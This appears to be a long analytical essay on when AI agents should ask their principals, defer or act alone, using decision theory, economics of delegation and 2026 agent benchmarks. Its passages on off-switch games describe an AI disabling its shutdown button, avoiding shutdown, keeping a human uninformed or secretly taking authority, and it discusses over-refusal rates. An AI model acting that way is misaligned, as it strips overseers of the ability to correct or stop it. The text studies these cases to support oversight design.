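Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a 1999 program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. Each time the user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Based on this estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

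Horvitz gave a utility to each combination of acting or not acting and the user wanting help or not. Let m be what the user loses if the program does nothing when he wanted help, and w what he loses if it acts when he didn't. Doing nothing loses pm on average and acting loses (1 − p)w, so acting is better when p is above

p* = w/(w + m).

If m is 0.6 and w is 1, p* is 62.5%. Now let the program ask a question that costs the user c and that he always answers correctly. Asking loses c whatever he wants, so it is the best option when

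c/m < p < 1 − c/w.

Below the lower threshold the program should stay silent, and above the upper one it should act.

| Cost of asking | Program asks when p is between |
| --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 8% and 95% |
| 0.1 | 17% and 90% |
| 0.2 | 33% and 80% |
| 0.3 | 50% and 70% |
| 0.375 or more | Never |

The two thresholds meet at p* when c reaches mw/(m + w), which is 0.375 here. A question is often more annoying to someone who wasn't thinking of scheduling anything. If c is 0.2 in that case and 0.1 otherwise, the lower threshold rises from 17% to 29%, while the upper one barely moves. The program should then stay silent more often, but act without asking about as often as before.

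Horvitz also recommended doing less when unsure. If LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it displayed the whole week and let the user choose. Suppose a program produces a draft that is just as useful when the user wants it and easy to discard when he doesn't, so that w falls from 1 to 0.15. With c at 0.1, the program should then ask only when p is between 17% and 33%. Making mistakes easy to correct can save a user more interruptions than improving the program's guesses.

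### Principals who can't answer, or don't answer in time

A question helps only if the principal understands it and knows the answer. In the trip example, learning for certain whether she would enjoy the trip was worth 6. If there is only a 50% chance that she can tell, and the assistant otherwise uses its own estimate, asking is worth 3 before subtracting the burden on her. If that burden is 2, the net gain is 1. Describing the resort first adds 1.5 to the burden but raises the chance of a useful answer to 80%. The net gain is then 0.8 × 6 − 3.5 = 1.3, so the longer conversation is slightly better.

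How much a question burdens the principal also depends on how many came before it. If the first question of the day burdens her by 1 unit, the second by 2 and the third by 3, an assistant with questions worth 6, 3, 2.5 and 1.5 units should ask only the two worth 6 and 3. If the question worth 1.5 comes up first, the assistant may do better to skip it, even though the answer is worth more than the interruption, because asking it would make later questions more burdensome.

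Research on adjustable autonomy studies machines that change how much they decide for themselves as circumstances change, such as when the principal isn't responding. Suppose an assistant must tell its principal's colleagues whether a meeting will go ahead. The principal's decision would be worth 7 and the assistant's 1. She has a 50% chance of replying in any ten-minute period. Keeping her colleagues waiting reduces the value by 1 in the first ten minutes, by another 2 in the next ten and by another 4 in the ten after that.

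Each further ten minutes of waiting brings an expected gain of 0.5 × 6 = 3. The assistant should therefore wait twenty minutes and then decide for itself, a plan worth 3.5. If the penalty for waiting kept doubling, waiting until she replied would carry an infinite expected penalty. If the assistant can postpone the meeting by half an hour, at a penalty of 1.5, she has an 87.5% chance of replying before the new deadline, and the plan is worth 4.75.

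If the principal doesn't reply, the assistant has discretion to decide only if she agreed to that beforehand, so it should settle with her in advance what it will do in that case. In *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) had a system learn how much to decide alone. It models how well it performs at each level of autonomy and what human help is available, then adjusts its level with experience, taking into account the burden of that help. They tested it on robot delivery and autonomous driving.

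### Objecting to an instruction

An objection interrupts the principal after she has made up her mind. It leaves the decision with her, so an agent can be reliable enough to object without being reliable enough to override her.

Consider again a principal who is right 90% of the time and an agent who is right 95% of the time, so the agent is right in 68% of their disagreements. Suppose following a wrong instruction does 10 units of harm and abandoning a right one does 30. When they disagree, overriding her does 2.9 more units of harm on average than deferring to her. If the agent objects instead, and she changes her mind 60% of the time when the agent is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong, the average harm is about 3.1 units lower than if it had deferred. Objecting is therefore worthwhile unless the interruption does more harm than that.

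An agent that is right only 80% of the time is right in 31% of these disagreements. Its objections lose about 0.2 on average before counting her time, because it talks her out of good decisions too often. This result depends heavily on how well she tells good objections from bad ones. If the agent persuaded her only 5% of the time when it was wrong, its objections would gain 0.8. It therefore helps her more by giving evidence she can check than by stating its conclusion forcefully.

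### Which preference to ask about

An agent that negotiates for its principal could ask her about dozens of preferences before each offer. The value of each question depends on whether the answer would change the offer.

Suppose an agent is negotiating the rent on a flat for a tenant. At $1,100 a month without parking, the flat would be worth $200 a month more to her than her next-best option. The landlord would include a parking space for another $100 a month. She values parking at either $60 or $160 a month, and the agent thinks the two are equally likely. Without consulting her, the agent would request parking, because her average gain would be $210 a month with it and $200 without it. If the agent consults her first, it can leave parking out when she values it at $60, which raises her average gain by $20 a month, to $230.

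The agent may be far less certain how much she values a balcony. But if every offer it is considering includes one, asking her is worth nothing because her answer can't affect the choice.

If the landlord might refuse the request for parking and end the talks, the agent should multiply her gain from that offer by the chance that he accepts. When that chance is below 77%, the agent should leave parking out even if she values it at $160, so asking her about parking is worthless. Each of the landlord's replies can change which offers are realistic, so the agent should recalculate before every round and stop asking once no remaining question is worth the interruption.

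The distinction between uncertainty and value also applies outside negotiation. *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* considers an agent that can ask its operator which action to take, now or in a situation that might arise later. Questions chosen for the largest expected gain tended to be more valuable than those chosen to reduce the agent's uncertainty the most. A hybrid of the two methods could do better than either.

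### Predicting what a supervisor would approve

Coding agents can propose hundreds of actions in a single project, too many for a supervisor to examine individually. Ou (2026), in *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning*, proposes a gateway that learns which actions she would approve. It allows an action if the estimated probability of approval is above an upper threshold, blocks it if the probability is below a lower threshold, and asks her about anything in between.

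The gateway models her tolerance for an action x as an unknown number f(x), and her probability of approving it as Φ(f(x)). It assumes that similar actions have similar values of f, so if she refuses one command that would delete data, the gateway becomes more cautious about related commands without her having to refuse each one. It gives more weight to her recent answers because her tolerance may change.

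Ou tested the gateway on a simulated supervisor, in six runs of 1,500 decisions each. After the initial learning phase, it decided 68% of actions without asking and was right about 97% of those. Ou also reports that it asked 508 questions on average in this period, compared with 940 for a system that always asked. That is about 54% of the actions, which doesn't match the 32% to 36% that Ou elsewhere reports were referred to the supervisor. Both figures are well above Ou's target of 10–15%. The simulated supervisor's behavior also matched the gateway's model of how people behave, which a real supervisor's may not.

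Asking about the actions whose approval was hardest to predict was a poor way to learn. With the same number of questions, the gateway classified 76.5% of actions correctly, against 78.4% when it chose its questions at random. The difference was small and varied between runs, but even matching random choice would count against the method. Ou attributes the result to the gateway never asking again about a type of action once it is confident, so it can't notice that the supervisor has changed her mind. Occasionally asking about those types of action could correct this.

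A more basic problem is that the gateway uses the same thresholds whatever is at stake, although the right upper threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. By the formula above, if a question counts as a loss of 1 and a bad edit as a loss of 20, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 95% sure. If the action could destroy a customer database, a loss of 10,000, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 99.99% sure.

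### The Oversight Game

The supervisor also has to decide when to pay attention. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models both decisions together. At each step, an existing AI agent proposes an action. A control layer around the agent chooses to play (go ahead) or ask, while the human simultaneously chooses to trust or oversee. The proposed action goes ahead unless the layer asks and the human oversees, in which case she can replace the action or shut the system down.

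In the main version, both players receive the same payoff at each step:

−λ if the executed action is unsafe, −c_ask if the agent asks, and −c_over if the human oversees.

If a proposed action is unsafe with probability q and the human can always make it safe, asking and overseeing together are worthwhile when qλ exceeds c_ask + c_over, where λ is the penalty for an unsafe action. In one experiment, λ is 50 and c_ask and c_over are 0.1 each, so asking and overseeing are worthwhile when the risk is above 0.4%.

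The paper's main guarantee is that if the agent does better by playing than by asking at some step, playing can't make the human worse off. This holds under two conditions. First, the game must have a potential function, a shared measure that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. Second, the part of the human's payoff outside this shared measure must not fall when the agent stops asking. An agent that gains by playing therefore raises the shared measure, and the human's payoff rises by at least as much.

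Identical payoffs satisfy both conditions, but they make the guarantee almost automatic, since whatever helps one player helps the other. If each player's payoff can differ from the shared payoff by up to κ per step, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent chooses to play, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1, that limit is 40, not far below the penalty of 50 for an unsafe action.

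Identical payoffs don't guarantee safety either. If the human always trusts, asking lowers the agent's payoff and changes nothing. If the agent always plays, overseeing is equally useless. Always playing and always trusting is therefore an equilibrium, however dangerous the actions are. Overman and Bayati prove that a safe equilibrium with the least possible oversight exists among the safe strategies, but that doesn't rule out the players settling into one where the agent never asks and the human never oversees.

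The players learned to avoid this in the experiments. In the first, an agent learned an efficient route across a grid, and the researchers then added lava. The simulated human could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, and corrected the agent by picking a safe move at random. Unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero, and the share of steps at which the players intervened fell from about 50% to 28%.

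The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant receives an incomplete instruction, such as a request to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without an amount. Two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters learned to play the agent and the human. In scenarios it hadn't trained on, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. The copy playing the human oversaw 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones.

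No real person took part, so the experiment can't show whether people would keep paying attention. The researchers had also built into the training rewards where the risks lay and how harmful each would be. An agent working from an incomplete list of unsafe actions would learn to act without asking at the dangerous steps missing from the list. The human couldn't intervene there, because the game lets her do so only when the agent asks.

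### Confirmation and binding commitments

An agent can have reason to ask for confirmation even if it doesn't try to learn what its principal wants. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes a robot that tries to preserve and increase people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In the simplest case, someone who can reliably bring about any of k outcomes has log₂ k bits of power.

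Such a robot sometimes checks an order before obeying, because the order might be a mistake and carrying out an irreversible order ends the person's chance to change her mind. But she gains nothing if the robot never obeys, so it must eventually act. In Heitzig and Potham's example, a person wants either A or B and gives the wrong response 10% of the time. If she fails to confirm an order, she starts again. Each step reduces the value of success by 1%.

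By their formula, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two, so one confirmation is best. If each step reduced the value of success by 10%, obeying at once would be best, at 0.81 against 0.77.

The benefit depends on her making each mistake independently. If she confirms every order out of habit, a confirmation prompt catches no mistakes and only delays the action, so her figure falls from 0.891 to 0.882.

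Heitzig and Potham also show that the robot has reason to make binding commitments about its future behaviour, because people can plan better when they know how it will react. For example, if an assistant can't book anything without a separate confirmation, its principal can ask about Thursday flights without worrying that it will buy a ticket. A commitment like this can replace many questions, since she doesn't have to keep checking what the assistant is about to do.

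The same objective that makes the robot ask before acting on an order would also make it refuse the most important correction. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the robot usually leaves its pause button working but disables a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently end the help it gives. It may even disable the pause button if the person it helps relies heavily on it or if it expects her to pause it too often. These results come from small theoretical models, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent testing of the whole approach.

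### Fixed checkpoints

Many deployed agents rely on simpler rules. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent consult a human if its chance of success is below a set level, if the action is irreversible, or if the action would exceed a spending limit. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar system that sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. It blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends everything else to a person.

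*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes how a platform for scientific computing applies such a policy. Its agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because an edit there could change the agent's own permissions. They must also ask before submitting any computing job. The developers haven't yet removed any of these approval requirements.

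Fixed rules make an agent ask some pointless questions. Sending a routine thank-you note is irreversible, but few people would want to approve each one. An agent using a computed threshold would send the note without asking, because so little is at stake. But a fixed rule still works when the agent's estimates are wrong. An agent that mistakenly believes it has a backup may estimate the loss from wrongly deleting a file at 20 when it is really 10,000. If it is 99% sure its principal wants the deletion, it will calculate an expected loss of 0.2 and won't ask if it counts the interruption as a loss of 1. A rule that requires approval for every deletion would make it ask anyway.

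A fixed rule protects only against the dangers its designers thought of. For example, an agent with a $100 limit per purchase can make thirty purchases of $90 without consulting anyone. A sensible design uses fixed checkpoints for the few actions that could do severe or permanent damage, including changes to the agent's own permissions, and computed thresholds for the rest.

Either method can ask too often. The *Two-Dimensional Framework* warns of approval fatigue, in which users click "approve" reflexively. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions a day, two of them harmful. If the principal has to approve all 100 and notices only 30% of the harmful ones, she stops 0.6 a day on average. If the agent asks about only the ten riskiest, which include 1.5 of the harmful ones on average, and she notices 90% of those, she stops 1.35. Each unnecessary question takes her time and also makes her later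 answers less reliable.

Some tools reduce prompts by letting users approve a type of action for a whole session. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that this collapses many decisions into one, which the user makes before seeing most of the actions. Habitual approval also misleads a system like Ou's. If the supervisor approves everything without reading it, the gateway will learn that she approves of everything and stop asking her.

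*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that when approvals are a formality, an agent is more autonomous in practice than its official settings suggest. It recommends measuring how quickly people approve actions and how often they edit or reject them. It also recommends inserting proposals with serious errors to test whether reviewers notice, while making sure the system blocks these actions before they take effect.

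The principal's attention doesn't help if they don't know the answer. The owner of the online shop with the failing checkout can't say whether a retry is safe. But once the agent has checked the logs, it can ask her something she does know, such as whether she would rather risk losing a sale or charging a customer twice.

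## Who should decide when the agent knows more but may want something else

The agent in the last section wanted what its principal wanted, so she could believe whatever it told her. Many agents have aims of their own. A department head knows better than the chief executive how much money a project needs, but he may want a bigger department. If she sets the budget alone, she wastes his knowledge. If she lets him set it, he may set it too high, and if she asks him first, he may slant his answer. Economists have worked out when each arrangement is best, and their results show how far an agent's better information can justify letting it decide.

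### Advice from a biased agent

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of slanted advice in 1982. It concerns cheap talk, or messages that are free to send and that the listener can't verify.

Suppose the budget x that the principal wants is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The department head knows x but wants x + b, and the principal knows his bias b but not x. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the chosen budget and the one that side wants. If the principal decides alone, she picks 1/2 and loses 1/12 (about 0.083) on average. If the department head decides, he picks x + b and she loses b².

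Now suppose she asks him first, and b = 0.1. If she believed any number he gave her, he would add 0.1 to x, so she can't trust an exact number. The most he can credibly tell her is whether x is above or below 0.3. She sets the budget at the average of the range he reports, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". When x is exactly 0.3, he wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two budgets, so he doesn't care which she picks. When x is lower he prefers 0.15, and when it is higher he prefers 0.65, so he has no reason to lie.

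A smaller bias allows more detailed messages. If the messages divide the range into N classes, her average loss is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3,

and N can be as large as the condition 2N(N − 1)b < 1 allows. The table gives her average loss with the most informative talk possible. Its last column anticipates an arrangement in which he decides but may not go above a cap.

| Agent's bias b | She decides alone | She decides after cheap talk | He decides | He decides, up to a cap |
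| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.083 | 0.0065 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

Once b reaches 0.25, talk conveys nothing. Below that, N is at least 2 and the second term of the formula is at least b², so she always does better by letting him decide than by asking him. Letting him decide is also better than deciding alone until b reaches 0.289, the standard deviation of x, which measures how little she knows. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, concludes more generally that a principal should delegate to a better-informed agent, instead of just talking to him, as long as their conflict isn't too large relative to her uncertainty.

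The case for delegating here depends on her being unable to check what he tells her. If he could prove what x is, she could ask for the proof and set the budget exactly right. He couldn't gain by refusing, because she knows he always wants more than x and would take a refusal to mean that x is low. An agent that can show its evidence therefore has a much weaker claim to decide than one that can only give its opinion.

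### Caps, intermediaries and vetoes

A principal can also delegate within limits. Bengt Holmström, who began the formal study of delegation in the 1970s, asked which choices she should leave open to the agent. In the budget example, the best limit is a cap of 1 − b. With b = 0.3, the department head may choose any budget up to 0.7. He chooses the budget he prefers when x is below 0.4, and 0.7 when x is higher. The cap cuts her loss from 0.090 to 0.054. Capped delegation beats deciding alone for any bias below 0.5, so she can benefit from delegating even to an agent she would never trust without a cap.

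Dessein finds that delegating to an intermediary is sometimes best. With b still at 0.3, the chief executive could let a finance director who likes budgets 0.15 too high make the decision. The department head's wishes are closer to the director's than to hers, so he can credibly tell the director whether x is above 0.2. Her loss is then 0.066, which is lower than if she decided alone or gave the department head a free hand, but higher than with the cap.

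Dessein also shows that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. An agent who expects a veto has reason to propose what she will accept instead of what fits the facts. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* points out that economic models of this sort assume the principal knows how biased the agent is, which is unrealistic for AI systems. This makes Dessein's result a weaker argument against off switches, because a veto is most valuable when the bias might be far larger than the principal thinks.

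### Formal and real authority

In 1997, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A chief executive who signs every budget without understanding it has formal authority, but her department heads have real authority. Signing may be sensible if their aims are close enough to hers and she has no time to learn more.

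The two economists also considered how the arrangement affects an agent's effort. Suppose a department head gains 10 if his boss adopts a proposal, but developing it takes effort he values at 6. If she overrules half of his proposals, he expects to gain only 5 from each, so he doesn't develop them and she loses the good ideas along with the bad ones. If she commits to letting him decide, he does the work.

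However, an agent who expects to make the decision may learn what serves him rather than his principal. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* considers an expert who chooses what to investigate. If he will make the decision, he finds out which action is best for him and takes it. If he will only advise, the principal discounts advice based on that kind of information, and in some cases this leads him to gather information that is equally useful to both of them. A principal who keeps the decision can therefore end up with information that is more useful to her, even if there is less of it.

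### Why taking authority differs from receiving it

When the department head sets the budget, the chief executive's loss is b² whether she gave him the authority or he took it by moving the money himself. But whether she gave him the authority matters to her when she has more than one agent or is unsure what an agent wants.

An agent's willingness to take over is no evidence that the principal would benefit. An agent with bias b loses 1/12 + b² on average if she decides alone and nothing if he decides, so he gains by taking over however biased he is. Suppose half of her department heads have a bias of 0.1 and the rest have a bias of 0.5. If all of them take control, her average loss is 0.13, which is worse than the 0.083 she would lose by never delegating. If agents can't appoint themselves, she can check their records and give authority only to those with the small bias, which lowers her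 average loss to 0.047.

An agent that can take authority can also ignore the limits on that authority. The cap of 0.7 protects her only if the department head respects it. When she grants authority, she knows who is deciding, can review the results and can take the authority back. If the agent takes control secretly, she loses the chance to find out that its bias was larger than either of them thought.

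For yes-or-no decisions, the principal may lose nothing by keeping the final say. Suppose a project is worth between −1 and 1 to her, with every value equally likely, and the agent gets that value plus 0.3 if it goes ahead. The agent recommends the project whenever it is worth more than −0.3 to her. Recommended projects are worth 0.35 to her on average, so she approves them, and the others are worth −0.65 on average, so she rejects them. The same projects go ahead whether the agent decides or advises, and she gains about 0.23 on average either way. In this case, the agent's better information doesn't require it to take the decision from her.

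### Shared aims and divided information

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant. In Garber and colleagues' partially observable version, each side knows only part of the situation, and even a machine that shares its principal's aims exactly can have a reason to disable its off switch and act.

In the main example, a human asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant receives code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, both sides receive the same payoff, and not running the code is worth 0.

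| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. If she has version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she stops it. If she has version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she lets it run. The average payoff is 1.

If the assistant waits with the older code, she blocks the +3 and allows the −1, which is the wrong result on both computers. The assistant does better to run the older code at once and wait only with the newer code, whose failure would crash her computer. The average payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and no other plan does as well if the two can't talk. Waiting with the older code goes wrong only because she doesn't know which code the assistant has. The assistant isn't selfish or mistaken about her goals, and she makes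 no errors.

The problem disappears if either side can tell the other what it knows.

| Arrangement | Average payoff |
| --- | --- |
| Assistant always waits | 1 |
| Assistant switches off with the older code and waits with the newer | 1.25 |
| Assistant runs the older code at once and waits with the newer | 1.75 |
| Assistant reports which code it has, and she decides | 2 |
| She reports which version she has, and the assistant decides | 2 |

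Garber and colleagues prove that this works in general. If the machine can communicate everything it has observed, always waiting is at least as good as any other plan. If the human can communicate everything she has observed, never waiting is at least as good. With full communication, either of them can therefore be the decision maker without any loss of payoff, so people can choose to keep the machine under human control.

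### How more information can reduce deference

Garber and colleagues show that a machine does not always defer more when the human is better informed. In their variant of the file example, the computer is equally likely to run version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code may be type A or type B.

| Her version | Type A code | Type B code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

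At first she can see only whether the version number begins with 1 or 2. She lets the code run on 2.0 and stops it otherwise. The assistant does best by always waiting for her decision, and the average payoff is 1. Then she learns to read the whole number. Running code of unknown type on 1.1 is worth 0.5 on average, so she now allows it there. This is good for type B code, but type A code now also runs on 1.1, where it is worth −2. An assistant with type A code therefore stops waiting and runs it on every computer, which averages 2/3, compared with 1/3 for waiting. The overall average payoff rises to 4/3.

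If the designers required the assistant to always wait, the better-informed human would still bring the payoff up to 7/6. In this example, that rule reduces the payoff by only 1/6, and informing her is worthwhile with or without it.

Giving the machine less information can also make it defer less often. In another example, a bug-fixing assistant waits for permission when a program has few or some bugs and acts alone when it has many. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it acts alone in both cases.

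Limited communication has mixed effects too. In one case, the human can send the machine a single yes-or-no signal about what she has seen. With the signal, the machine waits for her 40% of the time, acts alone 20% of the time and otherwise switches itself off. Without it, the machine waits 20% of the time and otherwise switches itself off, so it waits for her less often but never acts alone. A designer who mainly fears unapproved actions would therefore prefer the machine without the signal.

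Letting the machine send more messages can have a similar effect. Suppose it knows which of three situations it is in. With no messages, it may do best by always waiting. With two, it may use them for the two situations the human most needs to tell apart, and act alone in the third. In Garber and colleagues' example, the machine can do equally well by always waiting and using one message for two situations, but a slightly higher payoff in one cell of the payoff table would break the tie. With three messages, the machine can go back to always waiting without losing anything.

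### When a request works as a warning

A machine that can ask for help may still be unable to explain why it is asking. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* describes a warehouse robot that is about to fetch an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is failing, which the operator can't see from the floor. To her, fetching the item is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the shelf is unsound, so she expects a gain of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

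If the operator treats a request for approval as routine, she will approve it. Asking would then reduce the payoff by 100 and change nothing, so the robot goes ahead and the stack probably falls. If they both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she stops it. The robot thinks there is only a 50% chance that the operator has these values, but asking only in hazardous cases still gains an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 compared with never asking. A robot that asked about every shelf would lose this benefit, because the operator could no longer infer from a request that there was a hazard.

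People may not infer anything from a machine's decision to wait, and Garber and colleagues also study a human who doesn't. More information can make her decisions worse, and in one example it lowers the average payoff from 1/2 to 1/3. A machine helping such a person may therefore have a reason to keep her uninformed, in which case its greater knowledge would be a poor reason to give it control.

### How much these examples prove

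Garber and colleagues argue that a principal may have reason to mind a machine avoiding shutdown even when this raises her payoff, because the payoff in a model may not capture everything she cares about. If it leaves out something important, a machine that maximises it could avoid a shutdown that would have protected her.

Their results also assume that asking carries no penalty, that the game has one round and that both sides find the best joint plan. They prove that finding this plan is NP-complete in general, so no known method does it quickly for every large problem. The examples show that shared aims don't guarantee deference, but they leave open how often such situations arise in practice, so they don't show that real assistants will usually want to escape control.

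*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) responds by changing what the machine values. It claims that a small set of utilities guarantees corrigibility in an adapted version of the game, and it penalises any opening move that permanently removes future options. In the file example, a penalty above 1.5 for running the code unasked or for switching off would make the assistant wait every time. The payoff would then fall from 1.75 to 1 unless the assistant could report which code it had. A designer who adds such a penalty should therefore also give the machine a good way to explain what it knows.

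### Alignment, accuracy and reach

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Levinstein and colleagues ask when a principal should delegate to an agent if she is unsure about its alignment (how close its aims are to hers), its accuracy (how good its beliefs are) and its reach (which acts and problems are available to it).

In their first example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, with equal probability, or leave it shut and get 0. Opening it is worth 2 on average. Bob can first rule out one of the two values that aren't in the box. If he shared her aims, he would open it unless he had ruled out the 8, and delegating to him would be worth 2.33. But Bob values every payoff from opening at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, and she doesn't know which. If he values them at 4 more, he always opens the box, which is worth 2 to her. If he values them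 at 3 less, he opens it only after ruling out the −5, which is worth 1.83 to her. Delegating is worth about 1.92 on average, less than the 2 she gets by opening the box herself, so she should decide for herself. Bob's information would add 0.33 if he shared her aims, but his bias lowers the value of delegating by 0.42.

In another example, Alice and Bob have the same aims and beliefs, but Bob can reach more boxes. Alice faces one of three boxes at random, worth 2, 0 and 0 if she decides well, for an average of 0.67. Bob may face any of these or two better ones, worth 2.5 and 5, for an average of 1.9. Alice would still gain by delegating if he charged her a fee of 1. But if he could also reach a sixth box that was worth −10 to her and that he wanted to open, her average before any fee would fall to −0.08. Giving an agent more options makes its alignment more important when some of those options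 are very bad for the principal.

### Trust with one kind of problem or with any problem

Herrmann and colleagues show that delegating every kind of problem to an agent requires much more trust than delegating one kind. If the agent shares the principal's aims, the principal should be willing to let it decide everything only if she totally trusts its beliefs. Total trust means that, for any quantity and any threshold t, if she learns that the agent expects the quantity to be at least t, she also expects it to be at least t.

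If the agent's aims may also differ from the principal's, the condition concerns the agent's choices. The agent must prefer one act to another whenever the principal would do so after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants. Few principals could say this of any agent, human or artificial.

A principal can trust an agent with a narrower range of problems while disagreeing with it. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance of rain, and someone will offer her a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. The agent shares her aims. It puts the chance of rain at 60% when rain is coming and at 40% when it isn't, and she knows it is underconfident. Letting it decide is never worse for her than deciding alone, and it is better at prices between 40 and 60 cents. But if the price were 90 cents and she heard the 60% estimate, she would know rain was coming and want to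 buy, while the agent would refuse. She can reasonably let it handle every ticket of this kind, even though she would overrule some of its decisions if she knew its estimate.

A principal who delegates because an agent does well on average may gain more by keeping some problems for herself. If an agent gains her 5 on 95 problems out of 100 and loses her 40 on the other five, delegating all of them gains her an average of 2.75 per problem. If she can recognise the five and keep them for herself, at no gain or loss, the average rises to 4.75. But if the agent takes on a wider range of problems and loses her 40 on 12 out of 100, delegating everything loses her an average of 0.4 per problem, so an agent's good record on one set of problems can't show that she should trust it with another.

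### What evidence would settle a case

Before giving an agent authority, a principal needs to know how badly she would do by deciding herself. The department head's bias of 0.1 is acceptable because the principal's own guesses are much worse. If the principal had an independent estimate of x with a typical error of 0.05, she would lose only 0.0025 by using it, and should keep the decision.

Past decisions can help a principal separate an agent's bias from its random errors. With squared losses, an agent's average loss is the square of its average error plus the variance of its errors. Suppose 25 past budgets turned out to be 0.1 too high on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The agent's average loss is then about 0.0125, and 25 cases are enough to estimate its bias to within about 0.02. She can reduce the bias with a cap on the budget, but a cap would do little about random errors.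 Estimating the bias from past decisions requires that she learn afterwards what the right budget was and that the agent behave the same way when she isn't checking.

She should also find out whether the agent can show her its evidence, such as logs, a sensor reading or a quote from another supplier. If it can, she can get most of the benefit of its information and still decide herself. She has more reason to delegate if the evidence would take her a week to understand or the decision has to be made in seconds.

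For routine decisions, she can learn whether to delegate by trial and error. The extended version of *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* treats repeated delegation as a bandit problem, in which someone tries different options and gradually favours those that work best. In preliminary simulations, a standard learning method moved towards the best policy of delegating or deciding alone. But trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise, according to the paper. If an agent causes a disaster once in 1,000 decisions, there is about a 90% chance that a trial of 100 decisions will include no disasters.

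A trial must also cover the powers the agent will have afterwards. If the principal has only let the agent read a database, she can't tell from its record what it will do once it can delete one.

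## Whether AI agents can tell when to ask and when to stop

An agent needs to know roughly how likely it is to be wrong before it can apply a threshold for asking, and it must notice the limits of its authority to stay within them. In 2026, several research groups tested both abilities by giving AI agents requests that were incomplete, contradictory or impossible. The agents asked useful questions when researchers told them to clarify first. When they had to decide for themselves whether to ask, they failed to ask most of the important questions, and they often carried on after seeing a reason to stop.

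### Tasks an agent should leave undone

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The tasks in each pair differ in only one detail, and the agent should carry out one and refuse or query the other. For example, a user asks for a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a policy. In the version the agent shouldn't complete, the file's own data give the year as 2024 but the official register gives 2025.

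An agent scores on a pair of tasks only if it handles both correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that chooses between the two at random averages at most 25%. GPT-4o scored lowest, at 33.0%, and no model reached 60%.

| Model | Carried out tasks it should | Held back on tasks it should | Got both right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
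| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The two leading models would suit different work. Half of the benchmark's tasks call for restraint, which is probably a much larger share than in ordinary use. Suppose only 50 of every 1,000 requests call for it. At the benchmark's rates, Gemini 3.1 Pro would mishandle about 17 of those 50 and leave about 90 of the other 950 undone. Opus 4.7 would mishandle 10 or 11 and leave about 223 undone. Opus is the better choice only if mishandling a request that calls for restraint does at least 20 times as much harm as failing to carry out one that doesn't, which is plausible for bank transfers but not for weekly reports.

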